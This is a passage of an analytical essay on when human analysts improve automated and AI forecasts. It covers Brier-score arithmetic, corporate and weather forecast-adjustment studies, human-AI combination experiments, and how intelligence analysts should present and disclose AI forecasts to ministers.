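Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but the observer can be almost certain that the professor will stay at home.

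The Brier score shows how much such a fact can improve a forecast. Suppose the system gives a coalition a 20% chance of falling, and the analyst learns that its largest partner has privately decided to leave, which raises the risk to 90%. Changing the forecast to 90% improves the expected score by (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49. A baseless change of 10 points to a well-calibrated forecast worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so the gain from one such fact offsets the losses from 49 baseless changes.

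A false broken leg does much more harm. If the rumour is untrue and the risk is still 20%, changing the forecast to 90% makes it worse by 0.49, as much as the real one improved it. An analyst whose rumours of this kind prove right half the time should therefore forecast 55%, the average of 20% and 90%. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their changes are wrong than right.

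AI forecasters also search the news, so they may already have found an unusual fact like the broken leg that Meehl's formula left out. An analyst who raises the forecast because of a resignation reported that morning may be counting it twice. She should check what the system read before she changes the forecast. If it missed a public fact, she can add the fact and run the system again, which is usually more informative than guessing how far to move the number. Her best reasons for adjusting the forecast by hand are facts she can't give the system, such as those in a confidential cable.

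### Which changes helped in companies

The largest body of field evidence comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. A computer produces a first forecast from past sales, and planners then adjust it for events such as promotions. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

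The working paper behind that article, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes, and how often the planners moved the forecast in the right direction. Small changes are those below the median size for their group.

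| | Error before | Error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retail planners' small upward changes were wrong more often than right, and all their upward changes together doubled the median error. For the manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, which means that a minority of changes were far too large.

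Fildes and colleagues use the size of a change as a proxy for the reliability of the information behind it, assuming that planners make large changes only when they have good evidence. This fits Meehl's broken-leg exception, since a planner who knows about a big promotion may have information the model lacks. But size is only a rough sign of good information, and an analyst can't improve her forecasts by making all her changes bigger.

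The difference between upward and downward changes suggests optimism. Planners want their products to sell, so they may raise a forecast on thin evidence and lower it only when the evidence is hard to ignore. At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were also wrong, so the planners were not just raising their forecasts too early. If a ministry has friends in a government, its analysts may similarly be slow to raise the probability that those friends will lose power. The ministry should therefore score upward and downward changes separately.

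Some of the apparent benefit came from the poor quality of the machine forecasts. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but assuming that sales would stay the same would have given an error of 14.7%. A person who improves a poor machine forecast may still do worse than a simpler method.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The value of adjustments also depends on the situation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail field experiment in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short.

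Weather forecasters have a better record, perhaps because they see the outcome of their changes within days. David Novak and colleagues reported in 2014 that forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center improved next-day forecasts of an inch of rain or more by 20–40% over the two main American models and by 5–15% over the European model. They also generally improved temperature forecasts most when they made large changes, of at least 8°F. But they did not beat the best statistically corrected combination of many model runs. The study predates AI weather models, so it can't show whether forecasters still improve on today's best machine forecasts.

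### The arithmetic of averaging

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its forecasts if her errors are different from the machine's. When one is too high and the other too low, part of the error cancels. Let σ_M and σ_H be the standard deviations of the machine's and the human's errors, let ρ be the correlation between those errors, and assume that neither is too high or too low on average. If the human's number gets a weight *w* and the machine's gets 1 − *w*, the mean squared error of the combination is

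(1 − w)²σ_M² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Mσ_H

If a machine's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 and an analyst's have a standard deviation of 1.5, their mean squared errors are 1 and 2.25. With equal weights, the formula gives a combined mean squared error of (1 + 2.25 + 3ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is 0.81 if the errors are uncorrelated, about a fifth lower than the machine's alone, but 1.19 if the correlation is 0.5, about a fifth higher.

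Equal weights give too much influence to the weaker forecaster. The weight that minimises the error is

w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Mσ_H) / (σ_M² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Mσ_H)

| Correlation of errors | Error with equal weights | Best weight for the analyst | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best weight is positive only if ρ is below σ_M/σ_H, which here is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Above that, the analyst mostly repeats the machine's errors and adds some of her own, so the ministry should use the machine's number alone. (The formula then gives her a negative weight, which means moving the forecast away from hers. In practice nobody could estimate the correlation well enough to justify that.)

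Independent errors matter as much as skill in an analyst. If the ministry replaced this analyst with one who was as accurate as the machine but whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the machine's, the best combination of the two forecasts would have an error of 0.80. With the current analyst, who is less accurate but whose errors are independent of the machine's, the error is 0.69.

An analyst who reads the machine's answer first gives up some of this independence. Suppose her errors were uncorrelated with the machine's, and after seeing its number she moves four-fifths of the way towards it. Her new number is good, with an error of 0.73. But if her office treats her new number as a second opinion and averages it with the machine's, the machine's number gets nine-tenths of the weight and the error rises to 0.83. The office can avoid this if it has her original number on file, but it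 can't do much if she has also read the system's reasoning and, as a result, consulted the same newspapers and overlooked the same faction.

### How independent people and AI forecasters are

People and language models learn from much the same sources, so they tend to make similar errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

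Byun and Wilder also show why this matters more when nobody knows exactly how good the AI system is. If a decision-maker knew how the human's errors, the machine's errors and the truth were related, he could gain from any information the machine adds. Without that knowledge, he may want a rule that improves on the human's forecast at every level of machine performance he considers possible. In their model, such a rule exists if the machine's forecasts have some positive correlation with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only when the machine is good enough, and the human poor enough, to outweigh that correlation.

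Their model covers when to add a machine to a human forecaster, but the same reasoning applies to a ministry deciding whether to add human judgment to a good forecasting system. A manager who knows neither how accurate an analyst is nor how the analyst's errors relate to the system's has no guarantee that averaging the two forecasts will help.

Independence also helps when a machine forecast is combined with a market's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was less accurate than the consensus of busy prediction markets but still a useful addition to it, because the system's errors differed enough from the market's. A system that copied the market price would make the same errors, so combining the two would not improve the forecast.

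### What happens when people work with AI

In many workplaces, a person sees the machine's answer and decides what to do with it, rather than calculating an average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

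Human-AI combinations outperformed both people alone and the AI system alone when the people were better than the system (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (*g* = −0.54). The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an AI system was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, still below the system's own score. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

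The comparison is strict because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose beforehand. It also covers many tasks besides forecasting. It is still a warning for the ministry because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. On many questions, an ordinary analyst will therefore be in the group that made the machine's answer worse.

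Better AI does not seem to have changed this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers' October 2026 update on generative AI, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the larger loss may be due to chance.

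Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example with each handling different subtasks. In the ministry's case, the analyst might define the question and supply confidential facts while the system produces the forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues regard this finding as exploratory, since the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the authors themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the precise figures deserve some caution.

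### Experiments with forecasters

Experiments on forecasting itself mostly show that machines help people, which is easier to demonstrate than the reverse. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system built for a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over eight months, 1,085 users made forecasts on 398 questions. SAGE's statistical models, which predate large language models, extended past trends in data such as interest rates. Some users saw only the historical data, while others also saw the models' forecasts and could decide how much weight to give them. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to sources with better records.

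The hybrid system was more accurate than a purely human one, and skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecasts did better than those who saw only the data. However, only about 45% of the questions were clearly linked to the kind of single data series the main models needed, so many questions could not be answered without people. That is no longer true with systems that can attempt almost any question.

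In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group got GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in November 2023, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group got the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group got DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

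The good assistant reduced errors by 24% relative to the control group, and the deliberately poor one reduced them by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

The poor assistant probably helped because the control group had so little information. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide on a given day, and on some questions the groups' average errors differed by up to a factor of 1,000 before the researchers dealt with extreme answers. When asked directly about the flights, the poor assistant gave a number 46% too high, which is bad for a forecast but very useful to someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. Its users had the smallest errors of any group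 on that question and did not simply copy its answer. They may have used the conversation to find a sensible range and then chosen their own numbers.

This benefit would mostly disappear for an analyst who already knows the right range for her country. The experiment also had no group without an AI model, and its main comparison did not include the assistants' own forecasts, so it can't show whether the participants added anything to what GPT-4-Turbo would have forecast alone.

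### Letting a formula combine the answers

An organisation can collect human and machine answers separately and combine them with a formula, instead of asking the human to weigh the machine's answer. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each expert saw three pairs of research summaries. In each pair, one summary was real and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. The expert chose the one they thought was real and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The language models also chose between the summaries, and the researchers measured each model's confidence by how much more predictable one summary was to the model than the other.

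The method turns every answer into a signed number. An expert who chooses the first summary with a confidence of 80 counts as +80, and one who chooses the second with the same confidence counts as −80. The formula for the probability that the first summary is real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b_H x_H + b_M x_M))

where *x_H* and *x_M* are the signed confidences of the human and the machine. The researchers estimated *a*, *b_H* and *b_M* from past cases, so a team member whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy gets more weight. A hesitant machine then gives way to a confident expert, and the reverse.

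In a study by Yáñez and colleagues, the models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven combinations of models. Different cases were difficult for the experts and the models, and both were more often right when they were more confident. The experts never saw the models' answers, so their judgments were independent of the models. The researchers avoided the strongest available models because a human can add less to a much better one.

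A test with newer models found no such gain. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models judged new ventures before their outcomes were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was the most accurate. None of the human-model pairings the researchers examined improved on Gemini alone, including Gemini paired with the best human expert. Adding weaker judges to strong ones generally made the results worse.

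The two results are consistent with how averaging works. Averaging in a human's forecast helps when the human and machine are close in skill and make different errors. The skill gap was smaller in the neuroscience test, which also estimated each member's weight from data. A simple average with a much stronger machine would be more likely to make the forecast worse.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* combined finished judgements and did not let people respond to the models' answers. No published experiment seems to have had professional analysts edit or veto the forecasts of a system as good as the best of 2026. A ministry that wants to know whether its analysts improve such forecasts will have to collect the evidence itself.

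### Scoring the override

Companies call the gain in accuracy from changing a system's forecast "forecast value added". They usually calculate it from the system's forecast, the final forecast and the outcome. Those three numbers show whether a change helped, but not whether a planner who made the forecast worse lacked useful knowledge or had it and used it badly. Telling which also requires her own estimate from before she saw the system's forecast. The ministry's log already includes that estimate.

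The analyst should note in that log the reason for each change and whether the system already had the relevant fact. If a few days pass between the machine's forecast and her final number, she should rerun the system before settling on her number, since otherwise she gets credit for using news that came out after its forecast. When she withholds a forecast, she should keep its number in the log, or the record may omit both the system's worst and best forecasts.

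After the outcomes are known, she calculates the Brier score of all three numbers, and of the simple average of her independent estimate and the machine's. Suppose 200 questions give these results:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Machine | 0.180 |
| Analyst, before seeing the machine's forecast | 0.200 |
| Final number | 0.185 |
| Average of the machine's and the analyst's first number | 0.175 |

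Her changes made the forecasts slightly worse, so the minister would have done better with the machine's number. But she did know something useful, because the simple average of her number and the machine's is more accurate than the machine's alone. She has trouble combining the two numbers, and a formula could do that for her.

For any question, the Brier score of the average forecast equals the mean of the analyst's and the machine's scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. The average therefore beats the machine whenever the analyst's score is worse than the machine's by less than half the mean squared difference. In the example, the mean squared difference is 0.06, so averaging would have helped as long as the analyst's score was below 0.21.

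The differences in the table are small enough to be luck. If she typically changes a forecast by 15 points, the effect on the score varies by about 0.12 from question to question. With 200 questions, the 95% margin around the average effect is about 0.017 either way, much larger than the 0.005 by which her changes worsened the score. Showing an effect of 0.005 would take about 2,200 questions, and showing an effect of 0.02 would take about 140. Forecasts about the same country tend to go wrong together, so the number of questions needed is actually higher. A small team is better off pooling its records and looking for large effects.

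The most useful part of the log is the analysts' reasons for changing the machine's forecasts. If changes based on a specific fact the system lacked improve the score, but changes based on a general feeling do not, the ministry can allow only changes based on such facts. If even those don't help over a few hundred questions, the minister should get the machine's number unchanged, with the analyst's own estimate beside it.

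## Whether an analyst should interpret automated output before decision-makers see it

An analyst who can't make an automated forecast more accurate may still be useful to the decision-maker who receives it. She may notice that the forecast answers a slightly different question from his, or know that one of its sources is unreliable, and she can answer for the briefing if it turns out badly. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on other people to observe and interpret what they can't. An automated system that sends its output straight to the decision-maker takes over part of that work. Most of the direct evidence on whether it should comes from intelligence assessment, where analysts weigh secret and public information for governments.

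### What senior British officials wanted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security.

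Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise (a discussion of a simulated crisis) on election security with 16 senior officials. The officials received invented outputs from a plausible classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and had to decide how to respond.

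The officials questioned these outputs much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past, how experts had tested it and what data it was trained on. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from evidence a person could follow. They were also more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could work out the cause. They would therefore start an investigation based on an AI output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

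This distinction is sensible. If a system reports that the coalition's members of parliament have stopped voting together, the minister's staff can check the voting record. If it adds that a dispute over pensions caused the split, to check this they would need to know how the members would have voted without the dispute. A forecast falls somewhere in between, and the exercise didn't test one.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, and the others dropped out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a main text that anyone can read, technical detail on request, and short optional briefings by experts just before important meetings.

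The officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. The study also reports no comparison group that received the same claims from a human source, so the scrutiny was extra only relative to usual practice, which the researchers did not measure. The system was fictitious and had no track record, whereas a ministry with several hundred scored forecasts can offer some of the assurance these officials asked for. The two bodies that commissioned the study also have a stake in the role it gives to analysts.

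### From a page of measurements to one word

Hughes and colleagues propose a series of steps for communicating technical uncertainty to decision-makers. The analyst starts with many measurements of the AI model, including its error rates, its precision (the share of its warnings that prove right), its recall (also called sensitivity) and the origin of its training data. She condenses these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combines those into one confidence rating. The rating helps her choose a standard term for how likely the event is and write a statement of how sound the assessment is. A minister might read: "The coalition is likely to fall this year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement."

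Something useful disappears at each step. Suppose that the ministry has tested two warning systems on the same 100 coalitions, of which 20 fell.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 12 | 28 |
| Correct warnings | 11 | 19 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9 |
| Falls without a warning | 9 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If insurance costs 25 and an uninsured loss costs 100, a minister who insures after every warning pays an average of 12 per coalition with System A and 8 with System B. The accuracy figure does not reflect this difference because missed collapses and false alarms count equally as errors.

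The next step combines accuracy and consistency into a single rating. One system might average 90% accuracy but have dropped from 96% to 84% after the vendor replaced its underlying model, while another has been right 80% of the time every year. An analyst could reasonably rate both "moderate". But the minister ought to ask for new tests of the first system before he relies on it, while retesting the second would probably tell him little.

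Before a forecast reaches a minister, the analyst turns the probability into words. A 70% forecast becomes "likely or probable" on the British scale, a term that covers roughly 55% to 75%. If insurance against a loss of 100 costs 60, the minister should buy it when the risk is above 60%, but he can't tell from "likely" whether it is. He also won't notice if the forecast rises from 56% to 74% within a month, because the term stays the same. The problem is worse for rare disasters. "Remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, so a minister who would move embassy staff at a 2% risk of a coup can't tell from the phrase whether to move them.

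The analyst and the minister can also count the same doubt twice. If a system has a poor record, the analyst should move its 70% forecast towards the base rate, perhaps to 45%. If she then attaches low confidence for the same reason, the minister may discount the forecast again. Hughes and colleagues let the rating influence both the term and the confidence statement, so their scheme needs a rule about which doubts belong in each.

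Still, somebody has to simplify, because ministers are short of time. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it required any skill. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms and statistics. The analyst can avoid much of the loss from simplifying by first finding out what the minister has to decide. If she knows that his threshold is 60%, she can write that the forecast is above it and by how much.

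### What readers understand by "likely"

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, explained the trouble with such words in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds this meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

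Kent wanted analysts to use a few terms with fixed meanings, such as "probable" for about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. In *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught credit his essay with setting the agenda for the next 50 years of debate.

Britain and the United States now both have official scales. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British one, the Probability Yardstick. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the directive grew out of a law that Congress passed after inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the errors about Iraq's weapons. It contains five analytic standards and nine more detailed ones on tradecraft.

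| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to below 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

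The British and American scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 42% risk is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so no term covers exactly 50%.

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and numbers could make them look too precise. That is a fair reason not to write "55%" when an analyst only has a feeling that a coalition is in trouble. It is a much weaker reason for an automated forecast, because anyone with the system's record can check whether its 70% forecasts come true more often than its 60% forecasts.

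Readers may not use an official scale even when they have one. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has a similar scale. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the scale. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the sentence included the numerical range. Charts are not clearly better than words. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 experiment by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts responded slightly better to verbal probabilities than to visual ones but interpreted every format inconsistently.

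Misunderstanding a probability word makes a forecast less accurate than rounding its number does. Suppose a system's well-calibrated 70% forecast is reported as "likely". A reader who takes that to mean 65%, the middle of the British range for the word, adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. A reader who takes it to mean 90% adds 0.04, 16 times as much. An analyst who writes "likely (70%)" prevents both errors.

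Readers also confuse confidence ratings with probabilities. A minister may read "moderate confidence" as "about 50%". But a forecast of 50% can deserve high confidence, as for a coin toss, and a forecast of 95% can rest on a single doubtful source. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reports that confidence levels still confuse both analysts and readers, partly because agencies define them differently. Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior military readers of intelligence and eight analysts in Norway, and found that both groups struggled to think analytically about uncertainty.

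### One forecast, three routes to the minister

Suppose the system gives a 70% probability that "the prime minister will leave office or the cabinet will resign by 31 December". The minister must decide whether to pay 60 to insure his joint project against a possible loss of 100. Only a different coalition would cancel the project. The analyst has read a confidential cable, which the system can't see, reporting that the coalition partners may replace the prime minister and go on governing together.

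If the forecast goes straight to the minister, he sees the 70% a minute later. He asks the system why the risk is so high and what his government could do about it, and gets fluent answers. Since 70% is above his threshold of 60%, he buys the insurance. But much of the 70% may come from the chance of a change of prime minister, which would not harm the project.

In the second arrangement, the analyst interprets the forecast and may alter it. She notices that the question doesn't match the minister's problem and estimates a 45% chance that another coalition takes over. Her superiors approve the text, and that afternoon the minister reads that this is "a realistic possibility" and doesn't insure. If her 45% is right, she has saved him an average of 15. But someone may have planted the story in the cable to reassure foreign governments. If the risk to the project is close to 70%, her change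 costs him about 10 on average, and he has no reason to question it because he never learns that the machine produced a higher number.

In the third arrangement, the minister receives the system's forecast unaltered, along with the analyst's comment. The briefing gives the system's 70% estimate, the exact question the system was asked, and its record on similar forecasts. Below that, the analyst gives her own estimate of 45% for a change of coalition and explains that it depends on one confidential source. The minister can see that the two estimates are for different questions, and he can ask how good the source is.

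| | Direct delivery | Analyst may alter | Number beside comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the minister has it | A minute | Most of a day | A minute for the number, longer for the comment |
| Who can spot the mismatched question | Only the minister | The analyst | Both |
| What he sees if she disagrees | 70% | 45% | Both numbers and her reason |
| Who answers for the result | Unclear | The analyst | The system's owner for the number, the analyst for the comment |

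Under the third arrangement, a minister in a hurry might average 70% and 45%, although the result would answer neither question. If the machine's number arrives hours before the comment, he may become attached to it. Hughes and colleagues warn of such anchoring. In their example, an early AI report predicts an imminent attack and keeps influencing decision-makers after human analysts have concluded that the risk is lower. The ministry can hold the number back until the comment is ready, but then it loses the speed of the automated forecast.

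### What an intermediary adds

Besides matching the question to the decision, an analyst can check the sources. An AI output may combine reliable and unreliable reports, and one model's output may become another's input. A rumour from one newspaper can then look like several independent reports. An analyst who knows that the finance minister's brother owns the newspaper can give the rumour less weight. But she can't check every forecast this way, and Hughes and colleagues concede that checking by hand can use up the time the machine saved. They add that judging an output's relevance requires the analyst to know more about the subject than the model does, which is no longer a safe assumption.

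Apart from any legal duty, having an analyst interpret the forecast gives the minister someone who will answer for the assessment. Hughes and colleagues make the analyst responsible for evaluating the model's error rates and accounting for them in her conclusions. This protects the minister only if the analyst has the system's record and enough time to read it. Otherwise, her signature makes the forecast look better checked than it is.

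Independence is another reason for an analyst to interpret the output first. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies could control the systems that make accurate forecasts. He points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require assessments to be free from external influence, which is difficult to ensure if ministers see one company's forecast before anyone else has looked at it.

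Harford mainly argues that producing a forecast can be worth more than the forecast itself. He compares it to writing an essay, where a person who has a language model do the work misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He also mentions research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

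However, the person who does this thinking is the one who benefits from it. If the analyst reasons alone and sends the minister one word, the minister misses almost as much of the process as he would with a machine. Harford's example, a scenario exercise that brings experts and decision-makers together, supports having the analyst and minister spend an hour discussing what could bring the coalition down. It does not by itself support letting the analyst change the number.

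### What an intermediary costs

An analyst may now receive machine-generated connections in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and for someone to approve her text, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. A day's delay is unimportant if the question is whether a coalition will fall by December, but it could matter a great deal if the confidence vote is this afternoon.

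Anchoring also affects analysts, which is another reason for the analyst to log her own estimate before she opens the machine's.

An analyst can also filter out unwelcome results. Two former American officials and one current one told The Straits Times (*'Little lily pads'*, 2026) that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. They did not name the topics. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to stay silent. She used to brief the vice-president, and she says the National Security Council fired her in 2025 for being transgender, so she is not a neutral observer.

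The CIA's leadership accuses earlier analysts of the opposite bias. In February 2026 the agency's director ordered 19 reports from the past decade to be retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) described them as not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them from hundreds. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about any one report. If an agency kept the unedited version of each machine forecast, outsiders could at least see which forecasts analysts had changed, and in which direction.

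Direct access creates a different opportunity for abuse. Curlee writes that the White House declassified selected raw reports to back claims of election interference that the agencies' finished analysis would not support. A minister with his own forecasting system could similarly reword his question until he got a number he liked. The log should therefore include every question as well as every answer.

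The most ambitious argument against having an analyst interpret forecasts is that AI can discuss them with decision-makers as well as produce them. Robert de Neufville, who writes Telling the Future, asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need, but he thinks the harder problem is working out how to use their forecasts. The probability of one outcome is little help to decision-makers, who also need to know why that outcome is likely and what would change its probability. Assembling human forecasters to explore the alternatives is often too slow and expensive, but an AI system could answer a decision-maker's questions in detail. De Neufville works with Preseen, which would benefit if ministers accepted this argument. SCSP (2024), a think-tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, also expects AI systems eventually to answer policymakers' questions more directly.

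Officials may not wait for their agencies to decide. Another article in The Cipher Brief points out that political and military leaders can already choose from a growing number of commercial analysis services.

"Why?" and "what if we suspended aid?" are questions about causes. The senior officials in the British exercise trusted AI least on such questions, and in FRI's tests AI forecasters did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A system's good record of predicting whether governments fall does not show that its explanations are right. The case for having an analyst discuss the forecast with decision-makers is therefore stronger than the case for letting the analyst change it.

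No published experiment seems to have compared the three arrangements, so the choice is a matter of judgement. For a well-defined question on which the system has a scored record, sending decision-makers the unaltered forecast with the analyst's comment beside it seems the best default. The analyst should still be able to hold a forecast for a few hours if it answers the wrong question or relies on a false report, provided the log shows that she did. For questions about causes or the effects of policy, she should write the assessment herself and treat the system as one source. It is reasonable for the system to send daily updates straight to decision-makers when she has already checked the question.

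### When to tell the reader that AI was used

The people Hughes and colleagues interviewed generally thought that a final report need only state that AI was used. The researchers don't want every use labelled. Where AI only helped to confirm a source, mentioning it could burden the minister with useless information, and details about a tool might even lead the minister to give it too much weight. But if an important conclusion depends on an AI output, an error in that output may invalidate the whole assessment. The researchers therefore call for formal guidance on when AI use should be disclosed.

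The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires disclosure to recipients of intelligence data, for example through a watermark, when intelligence agencies' AI produced the data or substantially influenced it. It makes exceptions for operations, security, and the protection of sources and methods. It also largely exempts free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, so an analyst who lawfully relied on a free chatbot might have no duty under the directive to mention it.

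A practical test for whether the analyst should mention her use of AI is whether her conclusion would change if the AI output were wrong. The type of task is a poor guide. Even translation, which sounds like a minor use, can matter if her 45% estimate depends on one machine-translated sentence from a foreign party's internal memo. If the sentence means that the party will stay "until the budget", and the machine left those words out, her estimate would no longer be supported. AI summaries of 40 newspaper articles may need no mention if she has read the important articles herself.

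A bare label such as "AI was used" can raise or lower readers' trust, depending partly on whether they have seen the system make mistakes. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence work. However, Dreslin and Baweja cite interviews with expert decision-makers suggesting that certificates raise novices' trust but may lower experts' trust if they look like marketing.

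Disclosure is more useful when it helps the minister judge the forecast. The briefing could state that an AI system supplied the 70% figure, that 33 of its 50 earlier forecasts near 70% came true, and that it had not seen the embassy's reports. Dreslin and Baweja also describe a 2020 study by Siegling in which users lost less trust in an AI system after a failure if it had disclosed its uncertainty. A minister who has read the system's record is less likely to reject it when the coalition survives.

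### What intelligence agencies have adopted since 2024

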